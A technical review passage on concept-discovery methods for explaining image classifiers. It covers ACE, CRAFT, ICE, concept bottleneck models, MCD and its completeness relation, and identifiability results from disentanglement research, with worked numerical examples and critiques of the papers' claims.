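For the animal classifier, Yeh and colleagues raised both weights from 0.1 to 10 to keep the concepts interpretable in a deeper network. They generally advise choosing large weights that still leave completeness high, usually above 0.95. Because a change of angle within a plane lowers completeness by almost nothing, weights chosen this way can still change the concepts substantially. The concepts they display for each animal also had to score above 0.8 on the coherence measure, so a concept that mattered to the classifier but had dissimilar patches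 would not have appeared.

### Parts that can only add

A designer can get a similar effect without any penalty by restricting the form of the answer. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, introduced ICE, the method whose surrogate came up earlier. They collect the activations from every grid location in a class's images into a table *V* and split it by non-negative matrix factorisation:

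*V* = *SP* + *U*, with no negative numbers in *S* or *P*.

Each row of *P* is a concept direction, *S* holds the amount of each concept at each location, and *U* is the residual, which the search minimises. The split suits most image networks because they apply ReLU, which replaces negative activations with zero.

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) use the same factorisation on random crops of the images. They argue that it helps readers because every crop becomes a sum of parts with nothing subtracted, and because the constraint tends to set many entries to zero, so each crop contains few concepts. For the class "chain saw", they read the concepts as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The method also gave a plausible explanation of why a ResNet50 had labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like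 dirt and ski trousers, which are common in photographs of people shovelling snow.

A sum of parts cannot directly express a contrast. The two photographs from earlier, with activations (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), differ by (1, −1, 0), and that difference raises the logit from 0.7 to 2.7. PCA subtracts the average first, so it can reproduce both photographs' activations exactly with this contrast as its only concept. The best single non-negative concept is the equal-parts direction, which reconstructs both as (1.5, 1.5, 0) and gives both a logit of 1.7. Two non-negative concepts would restore the lost information, but readers would then see two separate concepts and have to work out that the network compares them.

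Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of faithfulness in two ResNet50 classifiers, one for ImageNet and one for 200 bird species. They replaced the activations with reconstructions from 5 to 50 concepts and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones. PCA was the most faithful and clustering the least. Non-negative factorisation came close to PCA but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew. They think this is because it doesn't allow negative numbers or subtract an average. In their abstract they claim superior interpretability and fidelity for non-negative factorisation, although PCA had higher fidelity in their own measurements.

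The small gap is encouraging for anyone who wants readable parts, but the comparison measures only how much information survives. It cannot show whether the network uses additive parts, because two sets of directions can preserve the same information and still describe it differently. PCA also constrains its directions, which must be at right angles.

CRAFT adds a second preference for readability. When people cannot make sense of a concept, the method takes the 10% of crops in which that concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues argue that networks gradually merge different patterns across layers, so a confusing late concept may consist of several clear early ones. Separating them can help readers understand how the late concept arose. But the later layers still receive the merged pattern, so an explanation that lists only the earlier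 patterns does not describe what those layers use.

Fel and colleagues recognise that concepts that make sense to people may not be the ones the model uses, and they estimate each concept's importance from its effect on the output. This ranks irrelevant concepts lower, but it cannot recover a pattern that the factorisation could not represent.

### Segments, and the segments thrown away

ACE favours interpretable concepts even earlier, before the network has processed anything. It segments images by colour and texture, so every candidate concept is a connected region that most people can point to and name. After clustering, ACE removes outliers, including clusters that come from a single image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this clean-up made the explanations easier for people to interpret.

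The restrictions rule out several cues a network might use. Vielhaben and colleagues object that the segmentation does not depend on the model, so the segments may not match the features the model uses. If a classifier responds to the position of the wheels relative to the windows, no single segment contains that pattern. Each segment can also belong to only one cluster, as Fel and colleagues point out, so a blue panel with white lettering must count as either paint or lettering. Vielhaben and colleagues add that ACE enlarges every segment to full image size, which discards its scale and can distort its proportions. A network that uses size to tell a toy van from a real one would lose that cue.

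The discarded segments are harder to assess. Some are meaningless scraps that can be removed without loss, but others may show a rare pattern, such as a photographer's watermark, that strongly affects the model's predictions for a few images. Zhang and colleagues note that ACE provides no way to measure this loss, because an analyst cannot turn its clusters back into a prediction. Factorisation at least leaves a residual that the analyst can inspect.

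### Regularising before training and after it

Vielhaben and colleagues warn that regularising can make a model look more interpretable than it is. Their warning concerns explanations of finished models, where regularising changes the description of the network but not the network itself. It does not apply to concepts that a model is trained to use.

Any harm from tidier concepts is also easier to notice when the model itself must use them, because the model may become less accurate and its builders will see that. Tidier concepts in a post-hoc explanation don't affect the model's accuracy, so users see more readable concepts and no obvious loss. They would have to measure faithfulness separately, with the difficulties described above.

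In *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) provide the ablation that Yeh and colleagues did not, for a model of the first type. Their model, ConRAT, reads a beer review, selects five ten-word passages as its concepts, and predicts the overall rating from a weighted sum of the five. One regulariser penalises overlap between the passages, and another similarity between their internal representations. People had marked which sentences in 994 reviews discussed appearance, aroma, palate, taste and the overall impression, so Antognini and Faltings could check whether the passages matched those sentences.

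| Version of ConRAT | Prediction accuracy | Agreement with human annotations (F-score) |
|---|---|---|
| Both regularisers | 89.64% | 26.90 |
| Without the overlap penalty | 91.05% | 18.37 |
| Without the similarity penalty | 90.85% | 16.95 |

Each regulariser lowered accuracy by a little over one point and raised agreement with people by 8 to 10 points. Antognini and Faltings say that spurious correlations certainly explain the higher accuracy without the regularisers, but they do not test this. The regularisers improved the model if that explanation is right, but otherwise they made it ignore useful evidence. In either case, the selected passages are the ones the model used.

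Zhang and colleagues describe a way to turn the second case into the first, which is to deploy the reconstruction from concepts as the classifier instead of using it to explain the original one. The explanation then matched the deployed model perfectly, and the previously hidden error appeared as a loss of accuracy, which was 2 to 5% with 30 or more concepts.

### Whether bottleneck models keep their side of the argument

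The case for regularising before training depends on each concept in the model matching its label. In a concept bottleneck model, the output depends on the unit labelled "white belly" whether or not that unit detects white bellies. Researchers call it leakage when a unit carries information about the class that its label does not describe.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measured how far labels and contents diverge. They define a model's flexibility as its capacity to improve its predictions by departing from the concepts' intended meanings. Their Clarity score combines three quantities: sparsity *S*, the share of concepts that are inactive for an image; precision *P*, the share of active concepts that human annotators marked as present; and classification accuracy *A*. The score is their harmonic mean,

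Clarity = 3 / (1/*S* + 1/*P* + 1/*A*),

which stays low if any of the three is low.

One experiment compared bottleneck models on the CUB bird photographs, which are annotated with 312 attributes. Some models learned to predict the attributes from the annotations. Others took their concept scores from CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP was almost no better than chance at recognising these attributes, yet the CLIP-based models classified birds about as well as the supervised ones.

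The most accurate model in Panousis and Marcos's main comparison used CLIP scores and classified 83.2% of the birds correctly, but its attribute precision was only 0.153. It activated about 51 attributes per photograph, of which roughly 8 were correct. In the paper's two example photographs, annotators had marked 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so picking attributes at random would give a precision of about 0.09. The model with the highest Clarity learned from the annotations. It activated about 11 attributes per photograph, more than half of them correct, and classified 77.5% of the birds correctly.

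Sparsity alone did not solve the problem. Label-Free CBM, an earlier method that uses few concepts per class, left 96% of the attributes inactive and still had a precision of only 0.169. Panousis and Marcos caution that the comparison may be unfair, because the method was designed for much larger sets of automatically generated concepts. Even so, the result weakens the simple version of the before-and-after argument. Building concepts into a model guarantees that it uses the concept units, but not that their names are right. A bottleneck model can look more interpretable than it is unless training or testing ties the units to their labels.

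Panousis and Marcos then showed the active concepts to 50 people and asked whether the model had probably classified each image correctly. Participants' average confidence correlated strongly with Clarity (*r* = 0.97) and almost as strongly with precision alone (0.94). However, the reported p-values imply only eight data points, and the study measured how much people trusted a model rather than how often their judgements of it were right. Accuracy correlated negatively with trust (−0.47), though with so few points this could be chance.

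A different regulariser attacks leakage directly. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With *X* as the image, *Z* as the network's internal representation, *C* as the concepts and *Y* as the class, they train the model to maximise

*I*(*Z*;*C*) + *I*(*C*;*Y*) − β*I*(*X*;*C*).

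The last term penalises concepts for holding information about the image, while the other two keep the concepts well supported by the network and useful for predicting the class. Training uses approximations of these quantities, and Galliamov and colleagues tried two versions.

They report that both versions raised class accuracy on the bird photographs for all seven types of bottleneck model they tried. For one standard type, class accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, concept accuracy rose from 95.6% to 96.1%, and a score for impurity within individual concepts fell from 4.69 to 2.01. On aPY, a smaller set of everyday objects and animals, class accuracy for the same type rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%.

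Class accuracy was not uniformly higher, contrary to Galliamov and colleagues' conclusion. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, it fell in 7 of the 14 comparisons, and concept accuracy fell in 12, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The reason for the gains is also uncertain. Ordinary bottleneck models sometimes held less information about the image than the regularised ones, although the penalty should have the opposite effect. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the ordinary models compress too much and discard useful information. Tests of six values of β were inconclusive, so the benefit may come partly from other changes introduced with the regulariser, such as a change in how concepts are represented.

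Still, the leakage scores improved in almost every comparison on the birds. A penalty can in principle make concepts purer without hurting predictions, because during training the network can move information out of a concept where it does not belong and learn to classify without it. A finished network cannot adapt to a post-hoc penalty. If its "livery" direction also carries information about windows, the penalty can remove windows from the description, but the network will still use that information.

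## Discovering concepts without interpretability regularisers

Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), which Vielhaben and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not penalise incoherent or similar concepts. A concept can have any number of dimensions and lie at any angle to the others. MCD looks for flat structures in the activations of a trained network and assigns whatever they don't cover to a residual. It then splits the logit into one contribution from each concept and one from the residual.

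### Grouping the activations

The analyst first chooses photographs, either from a single class or from the whole training set. ResNet50's last layer has a grid of 7 by 7 locations, so each photograph yields 49 activation vectors of 2,048 numbers. MCD takes a random sample of these vectors and groups them using sparse subspace clustering.

This technique works because vectors from the same plane can be combined to produce one another. Suppose patches of bodywork give the vectors (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (3, 3, 0), and patches of tyre give (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2). The vector (3, 3, 0) is the sum of the other two bodywork vectors, and (0, 0, 2) is twice the other tyre vector. No combination of bodywork vectors can produce a tyre vector, because every bodywork vector has 0 as its third entry.

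MCD therefore writes each activation vector *a_i* as a mixture of the others:

*a_i* ≈ *r_i*₁*a*₁ + … + *r_in**a_n*, with *r_ii* = 0.

The condition *r_ii* = 0 keeps a vector out of the mixture that represents it. A large sample allows many such mixtures, so MCD uses an elastic net to favour those with few, small coefficients. The elastic net penalises both the absolute sizes of the coefficients and their squares. It is also a regulariser and affects which concepts MCD finds, but it acts on the links between sample vectors. It does not reward readable concepts or limit how many an image can show.

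A second step, spectral clustering, links vectors *i* and *j* in a graph with strength |*r_ij*| + |*r_ji*| and divides the graph where the links are weak.

K-means would instead group the vectors by distance. A faint bodywork vector such as (0.2, 0.2, 0) lies much closer to a faint tyre vector, (0, 0, 0.2), than to the strong bodywork vector (3, 3, 0), so k-means could easily put the two faint vectors together. Subspace clustering would link the faint bodywork vector to the strong one because one is a multiple of the other.

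### A basis for each group and a residual for the rest

The groups contain only vectors from the sample, but the concepts must also apply to new photographs. MCD therefore runs PCA on each group and keeps the leading directions, which span the concept. A rule of thumb from 1971 determines how many directions to keep, so one concept may have 30 dimensions and another 60.

The concepts together usually fill only part of the 2,048-dimensional space. The residual consists of all directions at right angles to every concept. With *K* concepts, the averaged activations φ of a photograph then split into

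φ = φ₁ + … + φ*_K* + φ⊥,

where φ*_k* is the part that lies in concept *k* and φ⊥ is the part in the residual.

Only one such split exists if no concept contains a direction that can be made by combining directions from the other concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues state a weaker condition, that no two concepts overlap. Three different lines in a plane that meet only at the origin satisfy this condition, but a point in the plane can be split among them in infinitely many ways. The weaker condition is unlikely to cause trouble in their main experiments, where the concepts of a class take up roughly a tenth of the available dimensions.

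### Splitting the logit

At the last layer, the logit is *w* · φ + *b*. Multiplying each part of φ by the class weights gives the completeness relation:

logit = *w* · φ₁ + … + *w* · φ*_K* + *w* · φ⊥ + *b*.

Each term is one concept's contribution to this photograph's logit. Suppose a network has only three activations, which are (3, 2, 1) for some photograph, and a class has the weights (2, 1, −1) and a constant of zero. Concept A is the first axis, concept B is the second, and the third is the residual. Concept A contributes 2 × 3 = 6, concept B contributes 1 × 2 = 2, and the residual contributes −1 × 1 = −1, so the logit is 7.

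The contributions change if B is a diagonal direction made of equal parts of the first two entries. The activations now split into (1, 0, 0) for A, (2, 2, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for the residual, which contribute 2, 6 and −1. The logit is still 7. A's direction is unchanged, but its contribution has fallen from 6 to 2 because B now accounts for most of the first entry. When concepts are not at right angles, each one's contribution depends on which others are in the set.

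The sum is exact in both cases because the residual includes whatever the concepts miss. Kůr and colleagues show that MCD's completeness relation follows from this exact reconstruction and the linear last layer. An exact sum is no evidence that the concepts are good, because the relation would hold even if MCD had found none. The residual would then contain the whole activation vector and contribute the whole logit.

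MCD can also split the logit by location. For each concept, it applies the same formula to each of a photograph's 49 vectors and stretches the resulting grid over the image as a heatmap. The grid's average equals the concept's contribution. A separate activation map shows how strongly the concept is present at each location, measured by the length of the part of the vector that lies in the concept. For a concept with several dimensions, the two maps can differ considerably. In the earlier example with weights (1.5, −0.5, 1), the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) both lie in the plane of the first two entries and have the same length, 2.24. If that plane is a concept, it is equally present in both vectors, but the first contributes 2.5 and the second 0.5.

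Across the ten ImageNet classes that Vielhaben and colleagues studied, the activation maps had an average correlation of only 0.45 with the positive parts of the contribution maps. The researchers regard this as a successful sanity check. It also means that a map of where the "livery" concept is active doesn't show how much the concept contributed to the prediction.

### Completeness measured on the class weights

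The accuracy-based completeness score of Yeh and colleagues requires a trained surrogate. Vielhaben and colleagues compute theirs directly from the network's weights. They split *w* in the same way as the activations and define

completeness = 1 − |*w*⊥|² / |*w*|²,

where *w*⊥ is the part of the class weights that lies in the residual. The score is therefore one minus the residual's share of the squared weights. In the three-number example, the squared weights add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the residual holds 1 of the 6, so completeness is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. It is also 0.83 with the diagonal version of concept B, because the two concepts still span the same plane.

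This score needs no training or labels, but it ignores the activations. Suppose another photograph has the activations (3, 2, 10). The concepts still contribute 6 and 2, but the residual contributes −10, so the logit is −2. Completeness remains 0.83 even though the residual makes the logit negative. Conversely, if the third activation were zero in every photograph, its weight would lower the score without affecting any output.

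An uninformative concept can also easily reach a high score. A single direction along *w* has a completeness of 1, because the class weights have no component in the residual, but it shows only that the network computes the logit. MCD avoids this because its clustering step uses only the activations, not the class weights. The score is therefore a partly independent check of whether the directions in which activations form groups are also the directions that matter for the class.

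### Five concepts or 147

Vielhaben and colleagues tested MCD on a ResNet50 that others had retrained with an improved procedure. For each of ten ImageNet classes, including police van, zebra and golden retriever, they raised the number of concepts until completeness reached 0.5. They compared MCD with three variants: one that rotates MCD's concepts so that they are at right angles to each other, one that clusters the vectors with k-means, and plain PCA, which treats each direction as a separate concept. The table gives averages over the ten classes, except for the last column, which gives the researchers' visual impression of the concepts from example images of three classes.

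| Version | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Typical angle between concepts | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 68° | medium broad |
| MCD at right angles | 4.8 | 44.2 | 90° | one broad, the rest narrow |
| K-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 48° | very broad |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 90° | one broad, the rest narrow |

Vielhaben and colleagues call MCD's explanations more concise because MCD needed about five concepts where PCA needed 147. They label the PCA version ICE, but their comparison did not include non-negative factorisation, which Zhang and colleagues recommended for ICE.

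MCD's advantage over PCA is smaller than the counts of 5 and 147 suggest. Five concepts of 44 dimensions use about 212 directions in total, more than the 147 that PCA used to reach the same score. MCD's explanation is shorter because each concept spans more dimensions, and this is an improvement only if the 44 dimensions in a concept belong together. Vielhaben and colleagues recognise that a single enormous concept could cover everything. They argue that an explanation should have few but distinct concepts, and they prefer MCD to k-means for that reason.

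Even so, the groups pick out directions that matter to the class. MCD captured 50% of the squared weights, whereas about 212 directions chosen at random from the 2,048 would capture only 10% on average.

*Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) makes a similar comparison and also finds multidimensional concepts by subspace clustering. When it applied PCA to photographs of basketball, no concept corresponded to the ball. It obtained each concept's relevance from Integrated Gradients, a separate method for scoring input pixels, whereas MCD gets the contributions directly from the network's weights.

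### The half that nobody has named

At a completeness of 0.5, half of the squared length of the class weights lies in the residual, which is unlabelled. The concepts span about 212 directions, which leaves more than 1,800 in the residual.

The residual can noticeably affect individual predictions. In the police van photograph described earlier, all five concepts raised the logit and only the residual lowered it, so the five concepts' contributions alone would overestimate the logit. Vielhaben and colleagues describe the residual as mainly background, which is a reasonable reading of the images, but a region with more than 1,800 dimensions can contain many patterns at once.

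Kumar and Ahuja tested how well the concepts predict the network's outputs. They fitted MCD with five concepts per class to their ResNet-50 for everyday objects and animals, then evaluated it with SURF, which uses a surrogate that adds up the concepts' weighted scores. The surrogate picked the same class as the network for 99.4% of the test images, but it misplaced 0.426 of the probability on average. Its average logit error was 2.60, not far below the 3.17 for the fully random explanation in their sanity check.

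MCD recovers the logit exactly only by including what Kumar and Ahuja call "uninterpretable residuals". They say an explanation cannot show these to users, but Vielhaben and colleagues do display a heatmap of the residual. The heatmap shows where the residual acts but not what the network has detected there, which was the original complaint against heatmaps.

The error probably has other sources besides the residual. Each class's concepts come from images of that class alone, so they describe images of other classes poorly, and SURF counts errors on every class. The error also fell steadily as Kumar and Ahuja added concepts, then levelled off.

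More concepts shrink the residual without eliminating it. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) adapted MCD to start from image segments instead of grid locations. Its supplement reports that completeness for the same ten classes ranged from 0.65 with 11 concepts, for airliners, to 0.79 with 20, for police vans, which left between about a fifth and a third of the squared weight in the residual.

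The error from dropping the residual depends on the activations as well as the weights. Kůr and colleagues proved an upper limit on this error. For a single logit, the limit is the length of the class weights times the typical length of the discarded activations. They also measured the error on a ResNet-50 for five discovery methods, not including MCD. At the last layer, the error was only about a quarter of the limit, because the discarded activations lay mostly in directions to which the output is not very sensitive. This is mildly reassuring for MCD too, but the error can still be large when the limit is large.

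### What right angles do to the concepts

The orthogonal version of MCD comes closest to an experiment on a single constraint. It starts from the same concepts as ordinary MCD, keeps the one that adds most to completeness, then repeatedly adds another, rotated to be orthogonal to those already kept. The number of concepts and their dimensions stay the same, but the concepts look very different. In the example images, one was fairly broad and the others barely appeared.

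For golden retrievers, ordinary MCD separated the dog's head from its fur, and four of its five concepts contributed noticeably to the logit of one photograph. Neither the rotated version nor PCA separated head and fur, and only one concept contributed much in each. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the constraint probably prevents concepts from reflecting a natural similarity between related features.

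A small calculation shows how this can happen. The two directions from earlier, one for a van's windows and one for its livery, are 60 degrees apart. If a photograph and the class weights each contain one unit of both, the logit is 3 and each concept contributes 1.5. If we keep "windows" fixed and rotate "livery" until the two are at right angles, "windows" contributes 2.25 and "livery" 0.75, because everything the two had in common now counts as windows. If the original directions are only 30 degrees apart, the same change turns two equal contributions of 1.87 into 3.48 and 0.25.

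The experiment therefore gives good evidence that this way of imposing right angles distorts an explanation, but weaker evidence against right angles in general, because the procedure always favours the concept it keeps first. Turning both directions outwards by the same amount would have left the two contributions equal, at 1.5 each. PCA also favours its first direction, which captures as much of the variation as possible. The result also doesn't show how the softer penalty of Yeh and colleagues would behave, since that penalty pushes all the concepts apart at once.

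### Removing concepts from the image

Vielhaben and colleagues also compared the methods with a deletion test, which they call concept flipping. They assigned each location in a photograph to the concept most active there, or to the residual if that was more active. They then removed the concepts' regions one by one, largest contribution first, and inpainted the gaps. After each step they recorded the network's accuracy and the fraction of pixels removed. They did not run an insertion test, because it would have required far better inpainting.

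With PCA and the rotated version, removing the first concept changed accuracy, which then levelled off. This fits the pattern of one broad concept and many faint ones. Accuracy fell more steeply with MCD than with k-means or Ghorbani and colleagues' ACE, and Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD's concepts are the most faithful.

Two features of this deletion test limit the conclusion, apart from the general faults of such tests. ACE has no score for how much a concept matters in a particular photograph, so the researchers removed its concepts in order of their importance for the whole class. This puts ACE at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of its concepts. The researchers also never removed the regions assigned to the residual, so the test shows that the named concepts matter but not how much the network relies on the residual.

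Vielhaben and colleagues point out that a method could achieve the steepest possible fall by putting the entire object into one concept, which would be no more informative than an ordinary heatmap. They therefore look for a steep fall spread over several concepts, though how to balance steepness against spread is a matter of judgement.

### Three networks compared

Vielhaben and colleagues also used MCD to compare the original ResNet50, the retrained version used above, and Swin-T, a transformer that processes an image as a set of patches. The two ResNet50s have the same architecture, but the retrained one was trained with each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

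| Network | Accuracy on the ten classes | Completeness with five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80% | 0.89 |
| ResNet50, retrained | 84% | 0.49 |
| Swin-T | 86% | 0.84 |

Even with 30 concepts, the retrained ResNet scored lower than the original ResNet50 did with three. The unnamed half is therefore partly due to which network the main experiments used. In the original, five concepts left only 11% of the squared weight in the residual.

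Vielhaben and colleagues take the difference as a sign that retraining produced a richer structure in the activations. This may be right, but the score only measures how much of the class weights lies within the groups the clustering found. The score would also be low if the clustering had missed structure the retrained network uses, or if much of that network's weight lay in directions where the activations hardly vary.

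Their description of the concepts is less reliable than the scores. Based on example images for "beach wagon", they suggest that the original ResNet50's concepts were the car body, windows, roof, wheels and street. They call these narrower than the retrained network's concepts, which covered larger parts of the car, but when they summarise the same comparison, they say the retrained network builds on narrower concepts.

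### Choices that remain without the regularisers

MCD still assumes flat concepts, which suit the last layer better than earlier ones. At earlier layers, the concepts and the residual together still reconstruct the activations exactly, so Kůr and colleagues can show that the full set keeps all the information the output needs. But the logit can no longer be divided exactly among them. A concept's contribution can differ depending on whether it is added to an empty baseline or removed from the full activations, and neither set of contributions has to add up to the output. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest approximating the later layers with a linear model, but the contributions would then add up to the output only approximately.

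The clustering step has several settings. One balances sparse mixtures against robustness to noise, and Vielhaben and colleagues report that varying it between 5 and 50 changed the results little. Another removes outliers, which are vectors that the rest of the sample can reproduce only with large coefficients. Vielhaben and colleagues set this threshold at the 75th percentile, which suggests that they drop about a quarter of the sample before the final grouping.

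This step could drop a rare pattern such as a photographer's watermark, much as ACE can when it discards segments. But unlike ACE, MCD still counts the watermark's effect on the logit. If no concept covers the watermark, its effect appears in the residual, where an analyst could find it by looking for photographs with unusually large residual contributions.

Analysts also have to decide how many concepts to look for. MCD can estimate the number from the graph, using the largest gap in a list of values that describe how easily the graph separates into groups. In the main experiments, the target of 0.5 determined the number instead, and in the comparison of networks it was fixed at five. Grobrügge and colleagues used the average number of segments that a separate segmentation program found in each image. This gave 20 concepts for police vans, compared with five in the explanation by Vielhaben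 and colleagues.

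## Does leaving regularisers out recover the model's own concepts?

MCD's contributions always add up to the logit, and Vielhaben and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from this. They describe their concepts as "guaranteed to rely on the actual model reasoning via the completeness relation". They also warn that interpretability regularisers could obscure what the network has learned. Put together, the case for leaving regularisers out has three premises:

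1. A trained network has a definite set of concepts.
2. Interpretability regularisers distort that set.
3. A discovery method without them finds it.

Vielhaben and colleagues do not set out the argument this way, but the claim that MCD preserves the network's original structure depends on all three.

### Whether there is one set to find

A trained network computes a definite function, but many sets of directions at the last layer describe it equally well. If we replace the activations with a reversible mixture of their entries and undo the mixture in the class weights, each photograph's logit stays the same.

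The neurons could settle the choice, because ReLU acts on each entry separately and so gives the network one fixed set of axes. But Vielhaben and colleagues reject single neurons as too restrictive and look for groups among the activations. If every patch of bodywork gives a vector in one plane and every patch of tyre gives a multiple of (0, 0, 1), that grouping depends on the network and the photographs, not on the observer.

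Real activations may not group as cleanly. A location that covers both bodywork and tyre might have the activations (3, 3, 2), which fit neither group. Such mixtures are probably common, because each location in the last layer depends on a large part of the image. The groups can also change with the photographs the analyst chooses. The first premise is therefore plausible for a network whose activations separate well on those photographs, but doubtful for other networks.

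### Whether regularisers distort it

In the earlier example, a penalty on similar concepts moved the windows and livery directions from 60 to 90 degrees apart. This is a distortion if the patches' activations cluster around two directions 60 degrees apart. If the activations fill the plane evenly, no pair of directions is the original one, and the penalty only chooses among equally good descriptions. The argument that the penalty distorts the network's concepts is therefore no stronger than the argument that the network has a definite set of them.

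Even where such a set exists, the damage a regulariser does depends on how far the set departs from the designer's preferences. A penalty on similar concepts does little harm if the network's concepts are already nearly at right angles. But the analyst rarely knows this in advance.

### The same logit from different concepts

The third premise is the weakest, because different sets of concepts can give an exact sum. The following calculation is not from Vielhaben and colleagues, but it uses only their formulas.

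The network from earlier has activations (3, 2, 1) and class weights (2, 1, −1). With the first two axes as concepts, the contributions were 6 and 2, and the residual added −1, for a logit of 7. We now rotate both concept axes by 45 degrees within their plane, so that one concept combines the original two axes equally and the other is the first minus the second.

| Concept | Activation along it | Class weight along it | Contribution |
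|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parts of both | 5/√2 = 3.54 | 3/√2 = 2.12 | 7.5 |
| First minus second | 1/√2 = 0.71 | 1/√2 = 0.71 | 0.5 |

The residual still contributes −1, the logit is still 7 and completeness is still 0.83. But one concept now contributes fifteen times as much as the other, compared with three times before. Other angles can give the first concept any contribution from just below 0 to just above 8.

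In the extreme case, the single concept along the class weights contributes the entire 7 and leaves the residual with 0, but it explains nothing.

If any lists of numbers add up to φ, their products with *w* add up to *w* · φ, so the completeness relation holds for any set of concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues are right that fixing the concepts makes the split of the activations unique (given the condition on overlaps discussed earlier), but that does not make the concepts themselves unique.

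Defining concepts as subspaces removes some of the ambiguity. If the whole plane counts as one concept, it contributes 8 however its axes are rotated. Subspaces alone don't determine where one concept ends and the next begins, so MCD uses clustering to set the boundaries. In the comparison described earlier, k-means and PCA reached the same completeness as MCD with very different concepts.

### What a theorem rules out

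Researchers had already met this problem in disentanglement learning, which aims to train a network to describe each image by a few numbers. Each number should follow one factor behind the image, such as an object's colour or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can do this from images alone for arbitrary data.

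Their theorem shows that, for two or more independent factors, infinitely many reversible functions mix the factors so that each new factor depends on every original one, yet the new factors have exactly the same joint distribution as the originals. A method given only the images cannot determine which set of factors produced them.

The proof uses a rotation. Suppose two independent factors each follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with the same spread. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees makes each new axis a mix of both factors, but the cloud looks the same, as it would after any rotation. For factors with other distributions, Locatello and colleagues first stretch each one until it is bell-shaped, then rotate the cloud, then undo the stretching.

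The theorem does not transfer directly to concept discovery. It allows curved mixtures and assumes the method has only images, whereas MCD looks only for flat structures and can examine a trained network. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for the structure of real data, which may favour one solution over the others. The theorem still shows that a method needs some assumption that fits the data.

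Adding a regulariser did not reliably solve the problem either. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with different regularisers, six strengths of regularisation, seven data sets and 50 random starts for each combination. They scored how well each learned number matched a single factor. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in these scores, method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. A lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one, and the researchers found no dependable way to recognise the lucky runs without labels.

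### Conditions for recovering concepts

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) asked under what conditions concepts can be recovered from a trained network. They suppose that a known number of components, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, generated each image. A method identifies the components if every concept it finds is guaranteed to match exactly one of them, apart from order and scale. They call this a minimal requirement because there is no reason to trust a method on unknown components if it fails on known ones.

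All their results assume that the network encodes each component as a direction. Beyond that, they give four sets of sufficient conditions.

| Method | What must hold for the components | What must hold for the images or the network |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The network encodes them at right angles |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, with at most one normally distributed | No further condition |
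| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | No condition | Small changes in different components affect different pixels |
| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | No condition | Small changes affect pixels in patterns at right angles, whose relative strengths vary between images |

ICA looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent. DMA and IMA, which Leemann and colleagues introduced, instead examine which pixels each direction responds to. They also need a network that does not respond to image changes the components could not have caused. IMA's condition on relative strengths rules out cases like a sky made of two components, "left sky" and "right sky", which a method could equally well describe as "upper sky" and "lower sky".

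On two artificial data sets, the theory correctly predicted which method would work. When each component affected its own pixels, DMA recovered the components perfectly, and IMA failed because the relative strengths of the effects never varied. When the effects overlapped but were orthogonal, IMA recovered the components and DMA failed.

The harder tests used images of geometric bodies with six components, two of them correlated. Leemann and colleagues trained four kinds of disentanglement model on three versions of the data and scored the concepts from 0 to 1, where 1 means a one-to-one match. DMA or IMA beat the models' own axes, PCA and ICA in 11 of the 12 cases. The largest gain over a model's own axes was 29%, from 0.497 to 0.641. ICA scored 0.574 in that case, so the gain over the best older method was about 12%.

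In a small classifier trained on the same kind of images, the ranking of the methods depended on how strongly the components were correlated. Without correlations, ICA scored 0.652 and DMA 0.369. With the strongest correlation, DMA scored 0.435 and ICA 0.409. An analyst would therefore need to know how the components are related to choose the right method, but in ordinary concept discovery the components themselves are unknown.

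Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely satisfy their conditions strictly. They also aim to recover the components that generated the data, and these explain the network only if it encodes them separately. A classifier that has merged windows and livery into one direction, or has never learned about tyres, does not.

### Agreement between runs

If several sets of concepts fit equally well, a method may return a different set each time it runs. Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, found that interpretability regularisers reduced this problem.

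The method trains a separate network to redraw a classifier's input images from a few on-off switches and some continuous settings. Each switch is a concept, and training rewards switches that have a large effect on the classifier's output. There are two interpretability regularisers: one favours switches that change few pixels, and the other favours switches that only add ink when they turn on and only remove it when they turn off.

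Without these regularisers, one switch for a handwritten-digit classifier turned 4s, 7s and 9s into 1s. It had a large effect on the output but did not explain what made an image a 1. With the regularisers, the method found a switch for the top stroke, which separates 7 from 1.

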